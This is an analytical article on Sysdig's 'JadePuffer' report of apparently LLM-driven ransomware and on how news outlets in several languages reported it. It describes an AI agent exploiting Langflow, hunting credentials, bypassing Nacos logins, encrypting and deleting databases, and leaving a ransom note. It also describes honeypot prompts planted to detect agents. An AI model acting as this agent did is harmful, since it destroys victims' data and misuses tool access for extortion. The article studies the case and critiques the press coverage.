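# How the security industry and press received Sysdig's JadePuffer "agentic ransomware" report

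## What Sysdig reported and what it could observe

In a ransomware attack, the attacker makes an organisation's data unusable, usually by encrypting it, and demands payment for its return. Until recently people ran these attacks themselves, either working through a victim's network at a keyboard or writing a program in advance to do part of the job. On 1 July 2026 Sysdig, which sells cloud security software, published an account of an attack in which, by Sysdig's assessment, a large language model (LLM) had done this work instead. An LLM is an AI system trained on text that can write prose and code. An LLM connected to tools, so that it can act, read the result and choose its next step, is called an agent.

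Sysdig named the attacker JadePuffer and called this kind of attack "agentic ransomware". In *JADEPUFFER*, Michael Clark (2026), the company's director of threat research, also classed the attacker as an "agentic threat actor", meaning one whose capability comes from an AI agent and not from a human-driven toolkit. Four weeks earlier, Clark's *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (2026) had applied that label to an intruder that broke out of one application and copied the passwords stored for a whole group of machines. By late August Sysdig was tracking more than 100 such attackers, Clark told The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast in *JADEPUFFER* (2026). Most of them stopped at breaking in and stealing credentials, while JadePuffer went on to extortion.

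Sysdig distinguishes agentic threat actors by their autonomy. Using AI to write tools, as many criminals do, is not enough. In *Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026*, the company's strategist Crystal Morin (2026) argues that a person who prompts an LLM step by step leaves gaps in the timeline while they think, whereas an agent does not pause. The claim about JadePuffer is therefore that an AI agent, not a person, made the decisions during the attack, which is harder to establish than who wrote the code.

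### The attack

The attack involved two machines. The first ran Langflow, an open-source tool for building applications on top of LLMs. Older versions of Langflow have a flaw that lets a stranger run code on the machine without logging in. In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had already added it to its list of flaws that attackers exploit. Clark thinks Langflow machines attract intruders because they often hold keys to paid AI and cloud services, and because teams tend to put them online quickly and without network controls.

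Once inside, the agent collected information about the machine and searched it for secrets. It looked for API keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini, credentials for Chinese and American cloud providers, cryptocurrency wallets and database passwords. It copied the contents of Langflow's database to local files, searched them and then deleted them. Next, it looked for other services on the internal network and tried default passwords on them. One worked on a file store, where the agent listed the contents and opened files whose names suggested they held credentials. It also set up a scheduled task that ran every half hour and contacted the attacker's command-and-control server, which communicates with compromised computers.

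The real target was the second machine, an internet-facing production database server. It ran a MySQL database and Nacos, a service common in Alibaba-style systems that stores settings other programs depend on. The agent connected to the database with the administrator's credentials. It attacked Nacos in several ways at once, including a login bypass from 2021, and used its database access to add an administrator account directly to the Nacos records. It spent about eight minutes testing whether it could break out of the database onto the surrounding system, then removed its test table and wrote a marker to record that it had finished.

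The agent then moved to extortion. It encrypted 1,342 Nacos configuration records, deleted the originals and their history, and left a ransom note in a new database table, with a Bitcoin address and an email contact. Two minutes later it inserted the note again with the number of records added. It then deleted entire databases. Morin later said the extortion phase took about 30 minutes. Over the whole operation, Sysdig captured more than 600 separate programs from the agent. Clark's report gives times of day for some of these steps but no date. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* placed the attack in late June 2026 and noted that Sysdig had not named the victim.

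Clark says that none of the individual techniques was new or sophisticated, but his account of one of them seems inconsistent. He lists an unchanged default signing key among the old weaknesses the attack relied on. Yet he also records that when the agent tried to forge a login token, it got a reply that the server used a custom key, and it abandoned that route. The failed forgery made little difference to the outcome because the agent already had the administrator's credentials for the database.

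### Why payment could not restore the data

Ransomware operators normally sell victims the key that reverses the encryption. Here the agent's program generated a long random key, displayed it once as output, and used it to encrypt the records. Clark found no step in which the program stored the key or sent it anywhere, so a victim who paid would have had nobody to get it from.

The agent reacted to errors from its other programs, so it was clearly receiving their output. The displayed key could therefore have survived in a log of the agent's session on the attacker's side, which Sysdig could not observe. Clark treats the key as lost, and a victim would have had no reason to assume otherwise.

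The key would not have restored the deleted databases. According to a comment in the agent's code, their contents had already been sent to a backup server. Clark found no evidence that any data had been sent, and he warns readers to treat the comment as the agent's own claim. The ransom note also overstated the strength of the encryption, since MySQL uses a weaker form by default, but the practical effect on the victim was the same.

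### The evidence that an LLM did the work

Clark offers four lines of evidence, and they differ a good deal in strength.

Clark first points to the many plain-language comments in the agent's code. They explained why it was taking each step, including which databases offered the best return and which was the largest. He argues that people don't annotate throwaway one-line programs this way, whereas LLMs do so by default. The comments are good evidence that an LLM wrote the code, but weaker evidence of who was running it, since a person could have asked a chatbot for each program in turn and pasted in the answers.

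The speed of the corrections somewhat weakens that objection. Clark's best example is the new Nacos administrator account, which did not work at first.

| Time (UTC) | What the agent did | Seconds after the failed login |
|---|---|---|
| 19:34:24 | Created the administrator account | −12 |
| 19:34:36 | Tried to log in and failed | 0 |
| 19:34:48 | Tried a factory-set login and prepared a simpler password | 12 |
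| 19:35:07 | Deleted the account and created it again by another method | 31 |
| 19:35:18 | Logged in successfully | 42 |

Nacos stores passwords in scrambled form, and in its first attempt the agent had used a separate process to do the scrambling. Clark suggested that this process may have returned nothing, which would have left the stored password blank. The corrected 15-line program scrambled the password directly, checked that the necessary component was present, deleted the broken account and created a new one. The agent sent this fix 31 seconds after the failed login, and a login succeeded 11 seconds later.

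Clark argues that a person would need much longer than 31 seconds to read the error, find the cause, write the correction and submit it. That is surely right for someone working unaided. Someone with a chatbot's help could be faster, though it is hard to imagine them keeping up that pace across 600 programs, and by Morin's test their pauses ought to show. Clark gives a second-by-second timeline for this sequence only, so readers cannot check for pauses elsewhere.

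Clark points out that the agent's corrections fitted the particular fault. When the file store returned data in a different format from the one requested, the agent's next program read the new format. When MySQL refused to delete a database because another one depended on it, the next program switched off the dependency check, deleted the database and switched the check back on. A conventional script can also retry within seconds, but it could make these corrections only if its author had foreseen each failure on a system they might never have seen.

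The third line of evidence is the agent's response to planted text. In the July report, Clark writes that the target presented some free text and that the agent then did something that made sense only if it had understood the text. He says the same thing happened in sessions weeks apart, but he doesn't quote the text or say what the agent did.

On the Microsoft podcast, recorded for release on 26 August, he explained the method. Sysdig hides the location of a resource in a paragraph of ordinary sentences, which may be in a rare language, and encodes the paragraph. The paragraph has no fixed pattern for a conventional program to search for. If the intruder goes to that location, something must have decoded the paragraph and worked out what it meant. Clark's June report describes a case in which Sysdig had put a marker of this kind in an error message, and the intruder's software went to the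 address the marker gave.

Clark readily acknowledged that Sysdig did not invent the technique. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) had already used planted prompts on deliberately vulnerable online servers, together with response times, to pick out LLM agents among the attackers. The technique provides the most direct of Clark's four lines of evidence, because Sysdig set up the test itself and an ordinary scanner would fail it. A patient human could in principle pass, so the test works best alongside the evidence of speed. Unless Sysdig publishes the planted text and the relevant log, outsiders have to take the result on trust.

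The payment address is an odd item on the list, and Clark himself calls it an "unresolved" question. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is one that Bitcoin's developer documentation uses as a format example, so it will appear many times in LLM training data. It also belongs to a live wallet with 737 confirmed transactions, which has received about 46 bitcoin in total. The balance is zero because the owner moves every deposit out immediately.

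Clark gives two possible explanations for the address. The LLM may have reproduced it from its training data, in which case the wallet belongs to a third party who takes whatever is sent to it. Any ransom would then have gone to a stranger, and the mistake would be a telling sign that an LLM wrote the note. Or the operator, the person or group behind the attack, may have supplied the address of a wallet they control, which happens to match the documentation example. In that case, the address is not evidence of an LLM. Clark says that Sysdig cannot tell from its data which explanation is right. The wallet's deposits also cannot be used to measure JadePuffer's income, since nothing in his report ties any of them to this attack. When Clark restated the case for autonomy on 20 July in *JADEPUFFER evolves* (2026), he relied on the other three lines of evidence and left out the address.

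### What Sysdig saw and what it inferred

Sysdig observed the attack from the Langflow machine. Every program the agent sent passed through that machine, including those aimed at the database server, and Sysdig captured them there. It therefore had the code, the times and enough of the replies to tell which steps had failed. It had less direct evidence of the damage on the database server. For instance, the figure of 1,342 records appears in the agent's revised ransom note, and Clark cites no separate count from the server or its owner.

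Two phrases in the July report suggest that the machine Sysdig was recording so closely was a honeypot, a decoy system that defenders set up to study intruders. Clark writes that a file the agent had stolen landed "inside the jail", a term for a sealed-off part of a computer, and that Sysdig logged it as a captured artifact. He also mentions "planted" text. On the podcast, he confirmed that Sysdig had put that text on the system and said the database server belonged to a third party.

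Other facts also suggest that the Langflow machine was a decoy. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) recounts that in March the company put a fleet of decoy Langflow machines online to watch attackers exploit a different flaw. And according to Clark's second report, JadePuffer later got back into the same Langflow machine through the same hole, which the owner of an ordinary machine would have had good reason to close. Still, Clark does not call it a decoy in either JadePuffer report, and neither he nor Morin did so on the podcast. Sysdig has confirmed only the planted text. If the machine was a decoy, the secrets that the agent collected there may have been bait, and the harm to a real victim would have occurred entirely on the database server.

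Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions, which would show how much the operator had decided beforehand, including the target, the method and perhaps the wording of the note. This is a serious gap in the evidence for autonomy. Clark inferred that the 31-second correction happened "without human intervention" because the fix was fast and apt. The inference is reasonable, but Sysdig could not observe the operator's side to confirm it.

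The origin of the database credentials is also unknown. The agent already had the administrator's login when it reached the second server, and Sysdig had not seen it collect that login from the victim's systems. A person may have obtained the login, which helped make the attack possible. (Clark said in interviews after publication that a human had set the operation up.) Sysdig found no evidence that the attacker had copied data out of the victim's server, despite the claim in the code comment.

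There is good evidence, even without the Bitcoin address, that an LLM wrote these programs and adjusted them in response to the results. The claim that it worked without any human direction between the first step and the last is a weaker inference. No one outside Sysdig had checked the account when the first stories appeared. The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation* noted that neither the victim, the police nor another security firm had confirmed it, and that Sysdig sells products for detecting this type of attack.

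### The wording of the claim

Clark writes at the start of the July report that his team has captured "what we assess to be the first documented case of agentic ransomware", which he defines as "a complete extortion operation driven end-to-end by a large language model".

"We assess" presents the statement as the judgement of Sysdig's analysts, and "documented" leaves room for earlier cases that nobody recorded or published. The definition is less careful, because "end-to-end" could cover only the technical steps from break-in to ransom note, or it could also include choosing the victim and renting the servers. Clark adds to the ambiguity by using "JadePuffer" for the operator in some sentences and for the software in others. He clearly assumes that an operator exists, though, since one of his two readings of the Bitcoin address depends on that person having configured the agent.

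Sysdig has since added a link to its second report at the end of Clark's original report, but has left the original sentence unchanged. Within three weeks, on 21 July, Sysdig's Morin called JadePuffer "the first documented case of agentic ransomware", without the qualifier "what we assess to be".

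## How the English-language technology and security press reported it

News sites began covering Sysdig's report within a day. ThreatCluster, an automated tracker of security news, first recorded the story on the afternoon of 2 July, in an entry headed *JADEPUFFER: First Fully Autonomous Ransomware Attack Driven by AI* (2026), which lists The Register among its sources. The comparison below covers fourteen stories from thirteen other English-language outlets, most of them published between 3 and 14 July. Nearly all the reporters relied heavily on Clark's report, so readers can compare each story with it to see what the reporter kept, omitted or added.

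### From 3 to 14 July

Three of the stories appeared on 3 July. In Security Affairs' *JADEPUFFER: First End-to-End AI-Driven Ransomware Operation* (2026), Pierluigi Paganini described what Sysdig "assesses to be" the first ransomware operation driven end to end by an LLM. His wording is very close to Clark's, but the headline omits the qualifier. The Next Web's headline, *Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack* (2026), attributes the claim and continues "from start to finish, with no human at the keyboard". Privacy Guides' headline, *First Documented Ransomware Attack Ran Exclusively by Agentic AI Discovered* (2026), states the claim as fact, although the article presents it as something Sysdig's researchers believe.

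"No human at the keyboard" means only that nobody was typing during the attack. Someone could still have rented the servers, chosen the victim and started the agent. "Exclusively by agentic AI" is a broader claim that rules out even that involvement.

SecurityWeek and BleepingComputer, two specialist security news sites, ran headlines that treat the AI as a tool. The threat feed OffSeq republished them as *Agentic AI Used to Conduct Ransomware Attack via Langflow* and *JadePuffer ransomware used AI agent to automate entire attack*. Neither headline calls the attack a first. BleepingComputer included that claim in its summary and attributed it to the researchers.

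Five more stories followed on Monday 6 July. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware* (2026) used the most cautious verbs. Alan Velasco's *Researchers Uncover First Fully Agentic AI Ransomware Attack*, on the hardware site HotHardware, called JadePuffer "malicious software". That misses what was new in Sysdig's account, where JadePuffer is an attacker and the agent wrote hundreds of small programs as it went. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent exploits Langflow in first fully autonomous ransomware attack* (2026) gave a long and mostly faithful retelling.

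Akshaya Asokan (2026) presented Sysdig's claim of a "first" as fact in *Sysdig Uncovers First Known Agentic AI Run Ransomware Campaign*, a story for the security review site Expert Insights. Yet Asokan also wrote of a "threat group" and of "hackers" who moved from one system to the next, so a reader could easily think that people had carried out the steps. Asokan was probably just using the usual vocabulary of ransomware reporting, since the story contains nothing about what a human did.

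The Next Web ran a second story that day, *An AI agent just ran a full ransomware attack* (2026). The headline on the page no longer included "researchers say", although the title supplied to search engines still included "Sysdig says". The story credits Business Insider with reporting the attack first and takes a detail from BleepingComputer. It is shorter than the site's 3 July story and less careful, because it omits Sysdig's admission that it did not know where the database credentials came from.

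By the end of 6 July, Sysdig had also told reporters that a human had set the attack up, but only some later stories included this. ITPro's *'It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*, which was online by 7 July, made it the main point, with "there's a catch" in the headline and an explanation just below that the attack still needed a human. Campus Technology's *Cybersecurity Researchers Identify First Fully Autonomous AI-Driven Ransomware Attack*, published on 14 July, mentions the human's part well down the page and credits TechCrunch for it. TechRadar's *Experts warn of the 'first documented case of agentic ransomware'*, published on 8 July, leaves it out. Information Security Buzz's 10 July article also leaves it out, and quotes two security executives who still believed that no human had been involved.

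Two other stories are undated. Digital Trends' *AI agent reportedly carried out an entire ransomware attack on its own* hedges more than any other story, with "reportedly", "if confirmed" and "almost entirely". In TechFinitive's *When AI agents attack*, Davey Winder asked whether this was the first attack of its kind and answered that Sysdig "certainly thinks so".

### The headlines and the outside voices

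The table gives the verb that introduces the claim in each headline, or in the article's text if the headline has none. A headline counts as excluding a human if it says no person was at work or attributes the whole attack to the AI. "Implied" marks weaker phrases such as "fully agentic" and "end-to-end".

| Outlet | Date (July 2026) | Verb for the claim | Headline excludes a human? | People quoted from outside Sysdig |
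|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Affairs | 3 | "assesses" (text only) | Implied | 0 |
| The Next Web, first story | 3 | "say" | Yes | 0 |
| Privacy Guides | 3 | "discovered" | Yes | 0 |
| Infosecurity Magazine | 6 | "claim" | Implied | 1 |
| HotHardware (Velasco) | 6 | "uncover" | Implied | 0 |
| SiliconANGLE | 6 | "says" (text only) | Implied | 2 |
| Expert Insights (Asokan) | 6 | "uncovers" | No | 0 |
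| The Next Web, second story | 6 | "says" (text only) | Yes | 0 |
| ITPro | by 7 | "say" | No | 2 |
| TechRadar | 8 | "warn" | Yes | 0 |
| Information Security Buzz | 10 | "uncovers" | No | 4 |
| Campus Technology | 14 | "identify" | Implied | 0 |
| Digital Trends | undated | "reportedly" | Yes | 0 |
| TechFinitive | undated | "thinks" (text only) | Implied | 3 |

Only four of the fourteen headlines leave open whether the claim is true, by using "say", "claim" or "reportedly". "Uncover", "identify" and "discover" imply that it is true, although headlines with these verbs sound like attribution because they mention researchers.

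The texts are better, since all but Asokan's attribute the claim of a "first" to Sysdig or hedge it. However, the hedge usually covers only whether this was the first case, and many reporters then describe the agent's independence as settled. Velasco, for example, wrote that the attack "looks to be" the first of its kind, but stated as fact that the 31-second correction happened without human intervention. Clark had also written "without human intervention" about the correction, but that was his inference.

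Nine of the fourteen stories quote nobody from outside Sysdig, including all three from 3 July. The other five quote eleven outsiders, one of whom, Heath Renfrow of the recovery firm Fenix24, appears in two stories. All eleven work for companies that sell security products or services. None is a police officer, an academic or a representative of the victim, and none claims to have seen Sysdig's logs. They take Clark's account of the facts as given and comment on what the attack means for defenders.

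Some of these comments seem to be prepared statements. Infosecurity Magazine and TechFinitive print the same passage from Renfrow with the same punctuation error ("the fundamental-rapid patching"), which is hard to explain unless both copied the same written text. Shane Barney of Keeper Security, whom TechFinitive quotes, had also given a comment to the news site Hackread, and The Decoder reused it. Sending comments to several outlets isn't improper, but a reader who sees the same few executives quoted on several sites may overestimate how many people have looked into the case.

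Outside commentators made Information Security Buzz's story less accurate on one important point, the extent of human involvement. The site itself wrote only that there was "little apparent need for human intervention". But Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said that the attack ran "without a human operator at any stage", and Noelle Murata of Xcape also described a campaign without human intervention. The site published both comments without a correction four days after Sysdig had said otherwise, though they may well have been written earlier.

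### Infosecurity Magazine and TechRadar up close

Infosecurity Magazine attributes almost everything to Sysdig. It says Sysdig has released details of "what it claims to be" the world's first campaign of this kind, and it uses "claimed" again for the agent's abilities and the lessons that Sysdig drew. The page also links to the magazine's earlier story about a similar first, headed "Researchers Discover First Reported AI-Powered Ransomware". But the description that the magazine supplied to search engines states the new claim as fact, so people who saw only the search result would have missed the article's caution.

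One sentence in the article has no attribution: "Mass data destruction appears to have been the aim." This is the magazine's own inference. It is not unreasonable, because the agent deleted whole databases and nobody who paid could have expected to get the encrypted records back. Clark called the method "destructive" and headed one stage of the attack "Mass destruction".

Even so, it would have been safer to call destruction the attack's effect, because the result of an attack is poor evidence of its purpose, particularly when the attacker may have made a mistake. Someone who only wanted to destroy the data had no use for a ransom note, let alone a corrected one. The agent also ranked databases by expected return in its comments. This evidence fits either an extortion attempt in which the agent mishandled the key or one in which the operator never intended to give anything back. Deciding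 between these would require the agent's instructions, which Sysdig did not have.

TechRadar's headline quotes Clark's phrase "first documented case of agentic ransomware" but omits the "what we assess to be" that came before it. The headline also says, outside the quotation marks, that the attack was "run entirely by an LLM". The "experts" who give the warning are Sysdig researchers, and the article quotes no one else.

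The text opens with the question of whether ransomware has become "self-aware", which does not come up in Clark's report. It then correctly presents the "first" as something the researchers believe. The next sentence states, without attribution, that the attack was controlled "not by a remote operator" but by an LLM. Sysdig had begun describing a human's role in the attack two days before the text was published.

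In fairness to TechRadar, its reporter would not have learned about the human's part from Clark's original report. Sysdig never added it to that page, and a copy from mid-August still lacked it. Clark had also written that the evidence pointed to an autonomous agent "rather than a human operator", which is close to what TechRadar printed. But he had presented this as a conclusion from evidence, and a careful reader of the report alone could have seen from his remarks about "the operator" that somebody was behind the agent.

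TechRadar also got several details wrong:

- It says that "no key" was created. The agent did create one, and a copy might survive on the attacker's side.
- It describes "various acts of destruction" before the agent reached the database server. The only deletion that Clark reports from that stage is of the agent's own temporary copies of stolen data.
- It suggests that the LLM can "learn and improve" from attacks in the wild. Clark showed an agent correcting its errors within a session. He did not report that the underlying model learned anything from the attack.
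- It says that patching Langflow could have prevented the attack. A patch would have closed the way into the first machine, but the database server was itself open to the internet and the agent already had the administrator's login. An attacker could have connected to it from somewhere else.

The article also goes further than Clark by claiming that "anyone" can now run such an operation, and Infosecurity Magazine does so by stating that the stages need no expertise.

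### Which of Sysdig's qualifications survived

Clark's report contains at least six admissions or limits. The next table shows how many of the fourteen stories mentioned each one, even loosely.

| Qualification in Clark's report | Stories that kept it | Where other stories departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| The techniques were old or ordinary | 12 | Velasco and TechFinitive left it out |
| Paying could not recover the encrypted data | 7 | TechRadar kept the result but denied that a key existed |
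| No evidence that the agent had copied the victim's data out | 4 | Asokan called the encrypted records "exfiltrated" |
| The Bitcoin address has two possible explanations | 3 | Digital Trends wrote that it was not a genuine payment address |
| The origin of the database credentials is unknown | 2 | Asokan and Campus Technology wrote that the agent or attackers had used stolen credentials found earlier in the attack |
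| Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions | 0 | |

The two points that the press repeated most were also the most useful to reporters, and neither weakens the claim that an AI worked alone. The first is that paying the ransom gets the victim nothing, a striking detail that The Next Web introduced as "the cruel twist". The second is that the techniques were old, which leads naturally to the advice about installing updates at the end of many of the stories.

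The last two caveats in the table weaken Sysdig's "agentic ransomware" claim, because a person could still have supplied the login and planned the attack. Only Security Affairs and The Next Web, in its first story, told readers that the source of the login was unknown. ITPro went further and reported Clark's later statement that a human had found the credentials.

These points disappeared from the coverage partly because of where they appear in the report. Clark covers the login in three short sentences in the middle of a technical passage. He mentions the missing instructions only to explain why Sysdig could not settle the question of the Bitcoin address. Security Affairs and Privacy Guides both reported that Sysdig could not settle it, but neither gave the reason, which matters for much more than the address.

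Clark's summary probably misled some reporters as well. He writes in his conclusion that the agent "harvested and reused credentials", and anyone who read that without the earlier passage would naturally assume that the agent had used stolen credentials to get into the database. Campus Technology reported that it had. It also reported that Sysdig could not determine which AI model powered the agent. This comes close to the missing caveat, but identifying the model would not reveal what the operator had told it to do.

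Even cautious coverage was sometimes inaccurate about the payment address in the ransom note. Digital Trends, which hedged the most, said the note gave an example address from documentation "rather than a genuine payment address", although Clark had reported that the address belongs to a live wallet with hundreds of transactions. The Decoder, which is not one of the fourteen, was more careful than most about the lack of confirmation, but it said the address "likely" came from training data, while Clark had declined to choose between explanations.

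### What a story based on one company's report can establish

A reporter working from Clark's report can establish that Sysdig made the claim, when it did so and what evidence it offered. The reporter can also check some facts elsewhere, because the Langflow flaw, the official warning about it, the Bitcoin wallet's history and the documentation in which the wallet's address appears are all public. None of the fourteen stories describes a reporter making such checks. Even if every reporter had made them, the most important facts, what the agent did on the victim's server and who was directing it, would still have rested on Sysdig's unpublished records.

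The number of stories does little to corroborate Clark's report, as a mistake copied by four or five outlets shows. The report is inconsistent about whether Nacos still used its default signing key, which would have let the agent forge a login token. The Next Web wrote of a default key "that no one had ever changed", and Campus Technology also presented the forgery as part of the successful break-in. Security Affairs printed both of Clark's statements without pointing out that they conflict.

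Some reporters may also have drawn on each other, or on material that Sysdig sent out. The first Next Web story and the Security Affairs story, both published on 3 July, say that ransomware has always needed a skilled person "somewhere in the loop", a phrase that is not in Clark's report. SiliconANGLE's explanation of how Sysdig recognised an LLM also closely matches The Next Web's. Both say the code "gave it away" with "plain-English notes" that no human attacker "bothers to write", and these phrases are not Clark's either. The overlap doesn't show who copied whom, but it is another reason not to count the stories as independent sources.

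The CyberScoop and TechCrunch interviews revealed that a human had prepared the attack, which readers could not have learned from Sysdig's original report. Expel, another security company, also warned on 6 July that the case was less automated than the headlines suggested, as Scout Scholes (2026) reported in *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)*.

The simpler version still spread into summaries and databases. The briefing service OODA Loop, in *JadePuffer: The First Complete LLM-Driven Ransomware Attack*, said that an LLM had "successfully performed extortion without a human operator", although Clark had reported a ransom demand but no payment. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry, *JADEPUFFER: First Fully Autonomous AI-Driven Ransomware Attack Targets Databases* (2026),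 says that the AI encrypted or deleted the records "without human intervention". The entry is labelled as AI-generated and carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. The reason it gives for listing the attack as an incident is that "the article explicitly describes" an AI system acting autonomously. A researcher who later used the database to count autonomous attacks would therefore include one based on a news description of Sysdig's claim.

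## How the story was told in other countries and languages

Most reporters who wrote the fourteen English-language stories had read Clark's report, but many writers in other countries worked from an English news story about it, which put them one step further from Sysdig's evidence. A few reported on the interviews of 6 July, in which Clark said that a human had set up the attack.

This section covers reports in Spanish, French, Italian, German, Ukrainian and Chinese, along with some English pages from Pakistan, Thailand, Germany, France and China. The sample is small, with at most three outlets in any language other than English. Chinese coverage matters most, because the attacked Nacos software comes from Alibaba and the agent searched for credentials for Chinese cloud services, but the sample includes only one short news item in Chinese. It includes nothing in Japanese or Russian.

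### From 3 to 6 July

The earliest item appeared around 3 July on the French developers' site Developpez.com. Its headline, *Un agent IA mène la « première » attaque par ransomware*, puts "first" in quotation marks, which attributes the claim to the researchers. The summary, however, states as fact that the agent handled every stage alone.

On 6 July, Amine Baba Aissa (2026) wrote in *Voici JADEPUFFER, le ransomware qui n'a plus besoin d'humain*, on the French technology site Numerama, that ransomware "no longer needs a human". The article's summary is more careful and uses the verb "affirment" (claim) for what Sysdig's researchers reported. A second, shorter summary on the same page omits the verb and rules out a human operator at any stage.

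The Spanish blog TIC's en la Web had covered the story two days earlier in an unsigned post, *JADEPUFFER no es un experimento* (2026). The post hedges by calling the attack "what they describe as" the first of its kind, and it recommends The Next Web's summary to anyone who would rather skip the technical report. The post itself seems to draw on that summary, since the two share phrases about no human "al teclado" (at the keyboard) and a default signing key that nobody had changed. The second detail is wrong, because the server's response to the agent indicated that it used a custom key.

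Four others credited BleepingComputer, which had attributed the "first" to Sysdig's researchers. They treated the claim very differently.

*Descubren el primer ataque de ransomware generado por completo por una IA*, by Gabriel Erard (2026) for the Spanish-language site Hipertextual, was the boldest account. Its headline adds that "your worst nightmare" has come true, and the text reports the discovery of the first fully AI-generated ransomware attack without hedging. Erard linked to Sysdig's report but departed from it in two places. He wrote that the agent encrypted "exfiltrated" information, although Clark had found no evidence that anyone copied data out of the victim's server. He also wrote that the Bitcoin wallet did not really work, although it is live.

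In Italy, Luca Colantuoni's *JadePuffer è il primo ransomware controllato da agente AI*, in Punto Informatico, was calmer in tone but just as categorical. He wrote that the agent completed every step "senza nessun intervento umano" (without any human intervention), and that it deleted the server's administrator account and then installed ransomware. In Clark's account, the agent deleted only the broken account it had just created and used the database's built-in encryption function, so there was no separate ransomware program to install.

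The Pakistani newspaper The News International published *Researchers uncover first fully autonomous AI ransomware attack* (2026) on 5 July. The headline states the claim as fact, but the first sentence attributes it and says that no human was "directly steering" the attack, which allows that a person may have prepared it. The reporter, Pareesa Afreen, was less precise about the technical details, calling JadePuffer malware and writing that it used "the same authentication bypass" on the second server, although the two machines had different flaws.

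ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, was the most cautious of the four. Its notice, *JADEPUFFER Operation Found Using an LLM Agent to Conduct Automated Ransomware Attacks* (2026), issued on 6 July, describes the attack as "assessed to be potentially the first documented case", which is weaker than Clark's own wording because it adds "potentially" to "assessed". ThaiCERT hedges only the claim that the case was the first, however, and presents the agent's ability to adapt "without requiring human instruction" as a finding.

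ThaiCERT also officially advised organisations to update Langflow, restrict outside access to critical services, review how they store credentials, and watch for unusual behaviour such as connections to unknown servers. The advice is sensible, but the notice does not mention Nacos, so a Thai company that ran Nacos and not Langflow could easily have missed that the notice applied to it.

### A translation that kept its source's slip

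The clearest case of copying is a Ukrainian article by Dmytro Syzov (2026), *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини* ("The first autonomous AI ransomware attack needed human control"), which the news site InternetUA published on 8 July. It closely translates TechCrunch's article about Clark's interview with CyberScoop.

TechCrunch's reporter wrote "coverage of the funding" in a sentence about how the press described Sysdig's discovery, but probably meant "finding". Syzov's text has the same phrase in Ukrainian, "У висвітленні фінансування" ("in coverage of the funding"), although the article mentions no funding.

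The translation also gets a name wrong. TechCrunch discussed a LinkedIn post by a Microsoft researcher called McDonald. The Ukrainian text gives the surname correctly in Cyrillic in one paragraph, but the next paragraph uses the restaurant chain's name, "McDonald's", in Latin letters. The text was probably machine-translated and nobody checked it closely. The picture still loads from TechCrunch's server, but the text mentions TechCrunch only as the outlet that Clark emailed and doesn't credit it as the source.

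Even so, InternetUA's translation carried over TechCrunch's correction as well as its slip, so its readers got a more accurate picture of the attack than Hipertextual's or Punto Informatico's did. They learned that a person had chosen the victim, supplied the servers and provided the database credentials. The headline perhaps overcorrects, because "human control" could suggest that someone supervised the agent as it worked, and Clark had said that the human took no part in the technical execution.

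### Chinese coverage

The one Chinese-language news item, *首个AI智能体勒索攻击'Jade Puffer'被发现* (2026) ("First AI-agent ransomware attack 'Jade Puffer' discovered"), is a single paragraph that the technology site DoNews published on the morning of 7 July. According to a disclaimer below it, an AI model generated the text automatically, and it is for reference only.

The item dates Sysdig's disclosure to 7 July, six days after the actual date. It also wrongly gives 31 seconds as the length of the whole operation, from the search for credentials to the ransom note. By Morin's account, the extortion phase alone took about 30 minutes.

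The meaning of the 31-second figure changed as other writers retold the story. Clark had reported that the agent sent one fix 31 seconds after one failed login. ThaiCERT described a general ability to adapt to errors within about 31 seconds, and Colantuoni wrote of the agent's reasoning for getting into the server in 31 seconds. DoNews later gave 31 seconds as the duration of the entire attack. These writers were not copying one another, so the meaning probably changed because the figure is memorable and the event it measures takes a sentence or two to explain.

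DoNews doesn't mention Alibaba, Nacos, or the agent's search for credentials for Chinese cloud services. It passes on a warning from an unnamed Microsoft security expert that such attacks may multiply. The expert is probably McDonald, whose LinkedIn post made a similar point.

The Chinese security company NSFOCUS gave a much fuller account in English in its *AI Security Incident Case*. It names Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and Huawei Cloud among the services whose credentials the agent sought, and describes the attack on Nacos in detail. It also reports that the origin of the database login is unknown and that the Bitcoin address is both a documentation example and an active wallet, two qualifications that most of the English-language press dropped.

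But NSFOCUS doesn't discuss what the case means for Chinese organisations, including how many of them run exposed Nacos servers, and it quotes nobody from Alibaba. Its closing advice, to include AI agents in threat models, would apply to companies in any country. Its references are BleepingComputer, Sysdig and one Chinese-language page, so there was more Chinese coverage than these two items. Their lack of a local angle is therefore weak evidence of how Chinese companies or officials reacted.

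### Checks, experts and advice

German outlets and companies added more than most, although some of what they added was wrong.

The Decoder, the German AI news site that had pointed out the lack of independent confirmation, was also one of the few to quote an outside expert. It quoted Shane Barney of Keeper Security, which sells tools for managing passwords and access. Barney cited a Keeper study in which 72 percent of organisations could not detect misuse of credentials in real time, and he recommended time limits on administrator access and live monitoring of sessions. The advice fits the case, but it also matches what Keeper sells, and The Decoder warned about commercial interest only in Sysdig's case.

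*AI Agent Executes First Fully Autonomous Ransomware Attack*, from the English edition of the German magazine it-daily, attributes the claim to Sysdig and lists the three Chinese cloud services. It also repeats the mistake about the signing key, presenting the forged login token as one way the agent gained higher privileges.

*Autonome Ransomware*, a German-language article by the security company Trend Micro, avoids that mistake and correctly reports that the agent dropped one line of attack after learning that the server used a custom secret. The article opens with "Zum ersten Mal" (for the first time), without a hedge. Its claim about human involvement is narrower than most, since it says only that no person sat at the keyboard between the break-in and the damage.

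Trend Micro also reported a check of its own, which is rare in this coverage. Its analysts confirmed that the ransom address appears in public Bitcoin documentation and concluded that it did not belong to the attacker. That conclusion does not follow from the address being in the documentation. Clark had found the same documentation and still left open the possibility that the operator controlled the wallet.

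Trend Micro was also too confident about the server to which the agent claimed to have copied data. Its article says the model invented the destination. Clark had made the weaker statement that he found no evidence of a transfer, and he told CyberScoop that the human behind the attack had supplied a server for stolen data. That may not be the server named in the agent's code, but it makes it less safe to assume that the model invented the destination.

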